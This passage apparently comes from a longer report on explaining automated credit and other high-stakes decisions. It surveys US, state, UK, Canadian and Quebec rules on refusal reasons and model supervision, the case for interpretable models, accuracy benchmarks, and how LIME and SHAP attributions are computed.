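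A machine learning model with hundreds of inputs has no column of points that shows why the lender refused an applicant, so the lender typically uses an attribution method, a post hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the output. Staff group related inputs, such as the number of late payments and the time since the last one, and match each group to a standard phrase. The program then prints the phrases for the groups that lowered the score most. Even if the attribution is accurate, the letter can mislead if staff grouped the inputs badly or chose a vague phrase.

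### The withdrawn federal circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that writes Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the first, published in May 2022, it said that a lender cannot use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The Bureau noted in a footnote that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders using them must still be able to validate the approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

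The second circular, from September 2023, concerned the last step, in which a lender matches the model's inputs to a phrase. A lender could not tick the closest item on the sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. If a model lowered applicants' scores because of their profession, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be an inadequate reason, because the applicants would not learn that the lender had considered their profession. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

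The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but the act, Regulation B and the official commentary stayed in place. A lender must still give specific principal reasons that accurately describe what it scored, and applicants can sue if it does not. A lender seems unlikely to meet that standard with a model it cannot explain, so the first circular's conclusion arguably follows from the remaining rules. But lenders no longer have the Bureau's explicit warning about validating post hoc methods, and applicants no longer have its worked examples of reasons that are too vague. A court would now have to reach those conclusions from the regulation itself.

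A careful lender would still follow the circulars. If it can't show that its attribution method identifies the right factors, it has no evidence that its letters are accurate.

### Colorado's new law

US federal law requires reasons for credit refusals, but most people refused a job or a home have no equally general right to reasons. Some states have begun to regulate several kinds of automated decisions. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The law firm briefing *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

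The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law would therefore still apply if a loan officer relied partly on the fictional bank's score, whereas the officer's involvement might exempt the decision under the GDPR.

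The definition of an automated system is also wide, covering any technology that uses personal data and computation to produce a score. A hand-written formula can therefore qualify, even though it would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act. Spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning are exempt. The bank might avoid the law if it keeps its formula in such a spreadsheet, but probably not if it builds the formula into its application software.

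If the result is adverse, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to request further information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used. The person can ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, but the deployer must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

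The 2024 law would have required the deployer to give the affected person the principal reasons for the decision, but the new law does not expressly require this. The human reviewer must have access to the "principal factors used to generate the output", but these are not on the list of things the deployer must send to the affected person. A rejected job applicant might learn that a ranking system played a part, which company made it and what data it used, but not what lowered their rank. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on these disclosures by 1 January 2027, and those rules could require more detail.

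Refused borrowers are better off because of the federal notice. A lender need not send a separate Colorado notice if its federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. An ordinary list of reasons would not be enough, because Colorado also requires the notice to cover the system's role and the person's rights. The lender can add a brief statement that it used an automated system, with instructions for getting more information.

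Several other exceptions matter to organisations choosing a method:

- The law excludes fraud prevention, advertising and checks for money laundering.
- Insurers that already follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.
- Health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt, but not when they hire staff. They also have disclosure duties when they use a system to decide who gets financial assistance.
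- Deployers can withhold trade secrets, but they must tell the person that they have withheld something.

Developers must give deployers the information they reasonably need to make these disclosures, or notify them if they withhold any. Without this rule, the buyer of a scoring system would have to negotiate for that information in its contract. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, so a person who receives a useless explanation cannot sue under this law. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

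### California's rules

California's privacy regulator has issued rules that give people a fuller explanation in fewer cases. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for those systems. Significant decisions are those about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care.

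California's rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An organisation avoids them if the person making the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A loan officer who accepts every score without reading the file would fail this test. One who weighs the evidence would take the decision outside California's rules, but not necessarily outside Colorado's.

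When the rules do apply, a person can ask for information about the system's logic. The answer must let them understand how the system processed their personal information to produce its output about them. The business must also explain how it used that output in the decision. This resembles the EU court's approach in *Dun & Bradstreet* and goes further than a list of reason codes.

However, many refused borrowers will not benefit, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. This includes most of what a bank collects from a personal loan applicant. The exemption applies to the data and not to the company as a whole, so a Californian bank could owe its job applicants a fuller explanation than its loan applicants.

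### Individual rights in the UK and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically on any ordinary legal basis except the new one for "recognised legitimate interests", and no longer need one of the old Article 22's three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use special categories of data, such as information about health.

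In exchange for this wider permission, the organisation must provide safeguards when it takes decisions about people without "meaningful human involvement". It must give them information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. UK courts can consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment when interpreting that right, but they do not have to follow it because the EU court decided the case after Brexit.

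If a loan officer is meaningfully involved in the decision, a refused borrower in the UK has no general right, comparable to the American one, to be told the lender's principal reasons. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses a regulated loan because of information from a credit reference agency must identify the agency. The borrower can then check the file, but may have to guess which entry led to the refusal.

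In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute published non-binding guidance that recommends matching an explanation to its context, including the decision's impact, its urgency and the audience. It is one of the few documents about explanations to affected people that explicitly tie the depth of an explanation to the stakes of the decision.

Since September 2023, the Canadian province of Quebec has required a business that makes a decision exclusively by automated processing to tell the person so. On request, the business must also disclose the personal information it used and the reasons, principal factors and parameters that led to the decision. The person can correct the information and put their case to an employee who can review the decision. In the loan example, "parameters" could plausibly include the 0.40 threshold, which a US notice can leave out. These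 rules may not apply if an employee takes part in the decision.

### What US bank supervisors ask about models

Bank supervisors care about explanation because of model risk, which is the possibility of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. This concern is separate from whether an applicant understands the refusal letter.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance in 2011 that US banks used for the next 15 years. The agencies asked banks to check that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it and compare its predictions with outcomes. In a 2021 handbook, the OCC addressed explainability directly, saying that the appropriate level depends on how a bank uses the model and on the risk of that use.

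On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced all of this. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes the 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded the OCC's handbook on model risk management and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The new guidance still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance. The bulletin announcing it, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), does not mention explainability. It describes a risk-based approach in which a practice that suits one bank may not suit another that has a different risk profile or uses the model differently. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

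The guidance also has little force. The OCC promises that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A bank still cannot rely on it to justify using an opaque credit model, because a statute that the agencies cannot waive requires the bank to give applicants accurate reasons.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes without such theories behind them. The fictional bank's formula might not count as a model if staff chose the points by judgement. It would be more likely to count if they estimated the points statistically from past loans, though the bank could still argue that such a short formula is not complex. The bank would owe the applicant the same reasons in both cases.

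The April guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies said they would ask for comments on banks' use of AI. In May, Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) noted that the OCC had listed "lack of explainability" among the governance problems of more advanced AI.

### The OCC's November 2026 framework

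The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice dated 4 November, introduces a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers tools that banks already use, including for credit decisions (OCC, 2026). Under the notice, the April guidance still applies to conventional models, while the new framework is more applicable to generative and agentic AI. A bank that uses machine learning only to calculate credit scores would therefore look mainly to the April guidance, while one that has an AI agent read applications and recommend decisions would look to the November framework.

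The framework's main principle is that controls can become stricter as the potential consequences of failure increase. A system's classification may depend on those consequences, how much agency the bank gives it and how closely people oversee it, with technical sophistication mattering less. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

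Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one factor in this classification, alongside the consequence of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and the impact on customers. Including explainability is compatible with the principle that consequences matter most, because a bank may take longer to notice and correct harmful errors in a system it cannot explain. According to the framework, opacity can also make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law. A bank that chooses an opaque system for lending may therefore have to accept closer human review and more testing.

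The framework creates no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster. It may still influence banks considerably, because they typically follow such guidance closely (Schroeder, 2026, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, Reuters).

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports three of its objections:

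- **Unexplained refusals.** The framework does not address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason.
- **Responsibility.** It omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks.
- **Consistency.** It is unclear about whether AI is a separate category of risk, which affects the limits and controls that banks set.

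The first objection is the most serious for applicants. The OCC can reply that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, including the duty to give reasons. But an examiner who follows a framework that has no specific questions about refusal letters may never check whether the reasons in them are true. Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Federal law already guarantees refused applicants a statement of reasons, at least on request, so the audits would probably add more than the guaranteed explanation.

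The second objection seems overstated. According to Morrison Foerster, a section on governance says that the board and senior management may set a risk appetite for AI and name accountable executives. Both steps are optional, and Better Markets could fairly object to that. The same section partly supports the third objection. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a distinct category of risk and does not require a separate risk appetite for it, yet it suggests that boards might set one. A bank could reconcile these positions by limiting false reasons in refusal letters under its existing appetite for compliance risk.

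Most US banks have both a state and a federal regulator. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks and that their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for AI in September 2026.

### The Federal Reserve and alternative data

New kinds of data can make refusals harder to justify even when the lender explains them accurately. *Alternative Data* (2026), an article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, defines alternative data as information not usually found in credit files or provided by applicants. It can be financial, such as the flow of money through a bank account, or non-financial, such as a person's education or online activity. The article presents financial data as more promising, particularly for people with no credit score or a short credit history.

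In November 2026 the Federal Reserve also warned, according to PYMNTS, that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending. For example, a model might penalise gaps in employment, which may be more common among women who have taken time off to care for children. "Employment history" would be an accurate reason for refusing such an applicant, but it would not show whether the lender could have predicted repayment equally well without that input.

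A lender that adds alternative data must therefore confirm that its reason codes name the new data when it matters to the decision, and must compare results across groups of applicants.

### Model supervision in Canada and the UK

In July 2026, Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions, according to *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026). The deadline is 1 May 2027, when guideline E-23 takes effect. The guideline was issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises federally regulated banks and insurers, and it covers all models, including AI.

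Under E-23, an institution gives each model a risk rating based on factors such as the model's purpose, complexity, autonomy, data reliability and effect on customers. This rating determines how intensively the institution reviews, approves and monitors the model. A machine learning model that refuses loans by itself would rate higher on several of these factors than a scorecard that advises a loan officer, so the institution would need stronger evidence that it understands the model.

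The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has had similar principles in force since May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. These banks sort their models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and when they assess the complexity of newer techniques, they can consider how interpretable and explainable the model is. They validate models in the higher tiers more rigorously. The board also has to set an appetite for model risk, whereas the OCC requires no separate appetite for AI.

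In both countries, supervisors expect a deeper explanation when a model carries more risk, and opacity can add to that risk. The requirements for refusal letters mostly don't vary with risk. A US lender must give equally specific reasons whether it refuses a $500 credit card or a mortgage, and whether it uses the fictional bank's short formula or a model with a thousand inputs. The complex model only makes it harder to check whether those reasons are true.

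## Models simple enough to read directly

A bank that uses an interpretable model has less to check, because the model's calculation is itself the explanation and the bank doesn't need a second method to produce one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should prefer such models whenever a decision can seriously harm someone. Her argument depends on how much accuracy organisations lose by using them, and results from 2026 have changed the estimate of that loss.

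### How readable models reach a decision

A scorecard estimates a risk by adding up points. Rudin gives an example with five items that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24 at release, and loses one for being 40 or older. The other two items also concern prior arrests. A table gives the risk for each total, such as 26.9% for 0 points, 50.0% for 1 and 73.1% for 2. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no points from the remaining items scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. A judge can read the whole model because it consists only of the five items and the table.

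A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the result. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

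This looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from data on Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where the analyst chooses λ. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

A generalised additive model is more flexible. It starts with a constant and adds one function for each input:

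Score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(missed payments)

Each function can have any shape. For example, extra income can help a lot up to 40 thousand and hardly at all after that. A scorecard is a special case where every function is a straight line or a few steps. To explain a score, the bank reads one value off each curve and adds them up.

The best-known recent version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the training. The software fits a small decision tree using one input, calculates the remaining errors, fits another small tree to those errors using the next input, and keeps cycling through the inputs. The trees for each input are then added together to give that input's curve.

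### Why the loan example needs a pairwise term

The fictional bank's formula is additive except for the 15-point penalty, which depends on two inputs at once. The scores below are for an income of 30 thousand, the same as the applicant's.

| | No missed payments | Two missed payments | Effect of the missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 0.40 | 56 | 36 | −20 |
| Debt ratio 0.45 | 53 | 18 | −35 |

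In an additive model, the effect of going from zero to two missed payments is f₃(2) − f₃(0) at every debt ratio, so it cannot be −20 at one ratio and −35 at another. Any additive model would therefore get at least one of these four scores wrong by at least 3.75 points, enough to reverse the decision for someone close to the pass mark of 50.

Adding a pairwise term, which is a function of two inputs together, fixes this. Here the term equals −15 if the debt ratio is above 0.40 and the applicant has missed any payment, and 0 otherwise. The model then matches the original formula exactly, and people can still read the extra term as a two-by-two table.

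EBMs can include pairwise terms. The software first fits the single-input curves, then picks the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, points out that this method can overlook two inputs that predict little separately but a lot together.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is either too complicated for anyone to understand or secret. Her case against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions runs roughly as follows:

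1. Any post hoc explanation of a black box is unfaithful somewhere.
2. For many problems, a large number of different models are about equally accurate.
3. A collection that large probably includes an interpretable model.
4. Organisations should therefore use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

#### Must a post hoc explanation be unfaithful?

Rudin argues that an explanation which reproduced everything the black box computes would be equivalent to the model, so the organisation wouldn't need the original. Any other explanation must differ from the model somewhere. One that agrees with it in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and its readers can't tell which cases those are.

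A simple model can match another model's outputs and still misrepresent how that model produces them. ProPublica journalists built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their imitation used race, and they accused COMPAS of depending on it. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the imitation gave similar results by a different calculation.

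This reasoning works against explanations that stand in for a whole model, but many explanations cover much less. The statement "with no missed payments, the score would have been 53" is exactly true, though it reproduces hardly any of the fictional bank's formula. A post hoc explanation must therefore be incomplete, but it can still be true. Rudin also objects to incompleteness, arguing that an explanation can leave out so much that it no longer makes sense.

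Readable models do not remove that problem entirely. The fictional bank knows its whole formula but still has to choose which two reasons to print in a refusal letter. With a readable model, though, a validator can check those reasons against the full calculation in a few minutes.

#### Are there usually many good models?

When many different models are about equally accurate, statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

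One reason to expect this set to be large is noise, the part of outcomes that depends on chance. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one falls ill, which no model can predict from the files. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how analysts working with noisy data find that complicated models fit accidents in the data, and so restrict themselves to simpler kinds of model. Within that smaller range, a larger fraction of the models come close to the best available.

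*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a simple, accurate model can be proved to exist before anyone has found it. Broadly, the set of good models must be large, and simple functions must be able to approximate the complicated ones closely. An analyst can't easily verify these conditions for a real dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rough test, which is to run several very different algorithms and compare their performance. If they all perform similarly, the set of good models is probably large.

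It may seem odd that a simple explanation of a black box must lose something while a simple replacement for it need not. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains the difference. An explanation has to imitate one particular complicated function. A replacement only has to predict what happens to people, so it can disagree with the black box about many of them and still be right equally often. (What such disagreement means for a single applicant is a separate problem.)

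The argument is weaker where outcomes involve little chance. In a later paper, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may not be as strong for such problems. Loan defaults and reoffending are noisy, so the theory suits them well. But it implies only that an accurate simple model is likely to exist, and a bank still needs to find one and measure its accuracy.

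### How much accuracy do readable models cost?

Rudin's examples come from lending and criminal justice. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and then explain it, but an additive model won a prize and interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes. On the Broward County data, the three-rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The COMPAS comparison is limited evidence because it doesn't test the list against the best machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

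Larger studies compare many models on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as a bank's loan records. They usually compare simple models with boosted trees, such as LightGBM and XGBoost, which combine hundreds of small decision trees. A common accuracy measure is AUC, which in lending is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. One AUC point is 0.01, or one more pair in a hundred ranked correctly.

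Krishnamoorthy tested six models on 24 real datasets from fields including credit, marketing and health:

| Model | Mean AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM with pairwise terms | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| Three compact rule-based models | 0.898 to 0.900 | 133 to 140 |

The EBM matched the boosted trees. The compact models, two of which Krishnamoorthy designed, scored about one AUC point lower and had far fewer parts. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, and also found no strict trade-off. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with only four pairwise terms ranked ahead of XGBoost on a collection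 of datasets with numerical outcomes.

Older evidence on credit is less favourable. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which those combining many models gained 3 to 5 AUC points. The 2015 comparison predates EBMs in their current form, so its result applies more to traditional scorecards than to modern additive models.

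#### The new competitors

Tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables, have replaced boosted trees as the most accurate models for this kind of data. A bank gives such a model its past loans and a new application, and the model returns a prediction without further training. The prediction depends on everything the model learned beforehand and on the whole table of past loans, so there is no short formula to read.

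*TabAbax* (2026) reports results from *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark with 51 datasets. The figures below show the percentage by which the best method's error was lower than each model's, averaged over the datasets, so lower figures are better. *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the formula for this measure.

| Model | All 51 datasets | 38 with categories to predict | 13 with numbers to predict |
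|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 3.3% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 17.7% | 20.0% | 11.2% |
| EBM, tuned | 21.2% | 22.7% | 16.9% |
| Linear model, tuned | 34.6% | 33.1% | 38.8% |

Predicting default belongs in the middle column. Suppose the best method reaches an AUC of 0.90 on some dataset, an error of 0.10. At their average figures, LimiX-2 would reach about 0.896, LightGBM about 0.875, the EBM about 0.871 and the linear model 0.850. Choosing an EBM would then lose about 0.4 AUC points against boosted trees and about 2.5 against LimiX-2. The larger gap is recent. In the TabArena results published in 2025, tuned LightGBM was only 9.0% behind the best method.

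Foundation models do well on credit data too. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets, and the newest foundation models had the best average results. Their advantage was largest when there were few past loans or few defaults to learn from. A lender launching a new product would therefore give up more predictive performance by insisting on a readable model than a lender with decades of records would.

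A particular bank can't work out from these averages what it would lose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a category, EBMs had a slight lead, but the other rankings changed from dataset to dataset. No measured property of the data reliably predicted which method would do best, so the bank has to try several on its own loans.

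Benchmarks keep the data fixed, so they also miss the gains from correcting it, which Rudin considers important. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

### Images, free text and very large models

Rudin's claim about equal accuracy applies mainly to data with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. A single pixel of an X-ray means nothing alone, so a points table for pixels would be useless. People also tend to agree on what a photograph shows, so image data has less of the noise that favours simple models. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, performs much better on images, and Baesens and colleagues call it the uncontested leader for both images and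 language.

Rudin's answer is to build some interpretability into the network. One design identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but the network learns its own measure of similarity, and nobody can follow that calculation as they could a scorecard. The network is therefore not an interpretable model in the sense used here.

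No readable model can do what a language model with billions of parameters does, including interpreting free text. A bank could avoid the problem by keeping free text out of the decision. If it wants an AI system to read applicants' letters, it has to rely on post hoc explanations, testing and human review.

### Should high-stakes users prefer readable models?

A reader who accepts the evidence on accuracy could still doubt that a preference for interpretable models should become a rule. Rudin discusses two possible rules. The stricter would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

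The results from 2026 make the stricter rule easier to avoid, because a vendor can more often show a real difference in accuracy. Under that rule, someone would also have to decide how small a difference counts as equal. The weaker rule doesn't require this decision, and it gives a board or regulator the figure it needs to judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of clarity. The weaker rule also requires the organisation to try a readable model, which costs money and needs skills that, as Rudin admits, many organisations lack.

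A model may also be less accurate in use than in tests. COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions, so if staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge with a five-item scorecard would see what was missing and could allow for it.

### What readability does not secure

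**Fairness.** A model can be easy to read and still be unfair. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a parole scoring system that anyone could read, and it counted being a "recent immigrant" against a prisoner. The three-rule list above predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no record. Readability makes such rules easy to find and challenge, but someone still has to look for them and object.

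A decision tree is normally easy to follow, but one with 10,000 nodes is practically uninterpretable, as Porębski notes in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*. The EBMs in Krishnamoorthy's tests had an average of 2,278 table entries. A loan officer could explain one decision briefly by looking up the few entries that apply to that person, but checking the whole model would take far longer.

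**Meaningful inputs.** Suppose the fictional bank added a term for "character", scored by a language model from the applicant's letter. The formula would still be short, but the applicant could learn only that their character score was low, not why. The same problem arises when a lender includes a credit agency's secret score in its scorecard.

*No silver bullet* argues that the explanations people read off trees and rule lists can contain unnecessary conditions. For example, Rudin's list predicts arrest for a 30-year-old with five prior offences. A judge reading down the list might say this is because the person is not a man of 18 to 20, is not 21 to 23 with two or three offences, and has more than three. Only the last condition matters, because the list predicts arrest for everyone with more than three prior offences. Software can find and remove the unnecessary conditions quickly.

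If two inputs are closely related, such as total debt and monthly repayments, very different sets of points can predict default equally well, so the points do not show which input causes it.

### Should criminal courts allow anything else?

Porębski proposes that criminal courts use only inherently interpretable models. These courts can imprison people, and the law has to protect the accused against a much more powerful state. The law also resolves doubts in the accused's favour. An approximate explanation leaves doubt about whether the model was right in a particular case, and the defence could use that doubt to undermine the verdict. Civil courts mostly settle disputes about money and value efficiency more, so Porębski would set a lower standard for them. He would not allow any court to use a black box without an adequate explanation.

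The main reply is that accuracy protects people too. *Stop comparing spells* describes two hypothetical models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and detects 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways nobody can fully interpret and detects 85%. For every 1,000 patients who go into cardiac arrest, the opaque model would detect 100 more, although a hospital would also need to know how many false alarms each model raises. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a similar argument by Watson and colleagues, who think doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

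*Stop comparing spells* responds that such gaps often exist because developers have invested too little in readable alternatives. That is a good reason to try harder to find a readable model before buying the opaque one, but it does not help a hospital that has tried and still finds a gap.

The reply is weaker in criminal justice. Accuracy also matters there, since a wrong prediction can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended. But three rules performed about as well as COMPAS, so a court that insists on readable models may lose little accuracy. And while a patient and a hospital both want the warning to be right, a defendant is opposing the prosecution and needs to be able to challenge the reasons for its case.

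## Attribution scores and how far they can be trusted

An organisation that uses a model too complex to read often explains its decisions with attributions, which give each input a share of the output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. Neither needs access to the model's internals. Software submits altered versions of a person's data and records how the output changes, which works as easily for a neural network as for the fictional bank's formula. The arithmetic is often correct, but the scores measure something narrower than most readers assume.

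### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one person. The software goes through four steps:

1. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text or adding random noise to an applicant's figures.
2. It obtains the model's output for each copy.
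3. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that the analyst sets. Close copies count most.
4. It picks a limited number of inputs and fits a linear formula to the weighted outputs.

The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. They estimate how fast the output changes as each input changes.

The width matters most when a model has thresholds. Suppose LIME tests the fictional applicant's debt ratio with three equally weighted copies. At ratios of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.47, the scores are 19.2, 18 and 16.8, and the fitted line falls by 0.6 points for each percentage point added to the ratio. At 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, the scores are 39, 18 and 12, and the line falls by 1.35 points. The narrow line is accurate for small changes but leaves out the 15-point penalty that disappears at 0.40. The wide line includes part of the penalty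 but gives the applicant a score of 23 instead of 18.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the person. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation fits the model there and telling the user. LIME also generates the copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the results.

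### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and divides the difference between the person's score and the score of a reference case among them.

The simplest version uses a single reference applicant, say one with an income of 40 thousand, a debt ratio of 0.30, no missed payments and a resulting score of 72. The refused applicant scored 18, so the difference to explain is 54 points. The software starts from the reference applicant's data, switches the inputs one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and records each change in the score. The order can affect these changes, so the software averages each input's change over every possible order.

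| Order of switching | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, missed payments | −10 | −9 | −35 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | −10 | −24 | −20 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | −10 | −9 | −35 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | −10 | −9 | −35 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | −10 | −24 | −20 |
| Missed payments, debt, income | −10 | −24 | −20 |
| **Average** | **−10** | **−16.5** | **−27.5** |

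The 15-point penalty applies only when there is both high debt and a missed payment, so the software assigns it to whichever of the two it switches later. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets 7.5 points on average.

The general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs that the software has already switched, and the sum covers every such set without i. The term v(S) is the score with the inputs in S at the person's values and the rest at the reference values, so the second bracket is the effect of also switching i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

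For missed payments, the effect is −20 if the debt ratio has not yet changed and −35 if it has. The weights are 1/3 if neither income nor debt has changed, 1/6 if only income has, 1/6 if only debt has, and 1/3 if both have. The share is therefore −20 × (1/3 + 1/6) − 35 × (1/6 + 1/3) = −27.5.

Lundberg and Lee show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this rule has three properties:

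- The shares add up exactly to the difference being explained.
- An input that is absent gets no share.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its share does not fall.

Under this result, the shares are unique only after someone chooses the reference case and decides what it means for an input to be absent.

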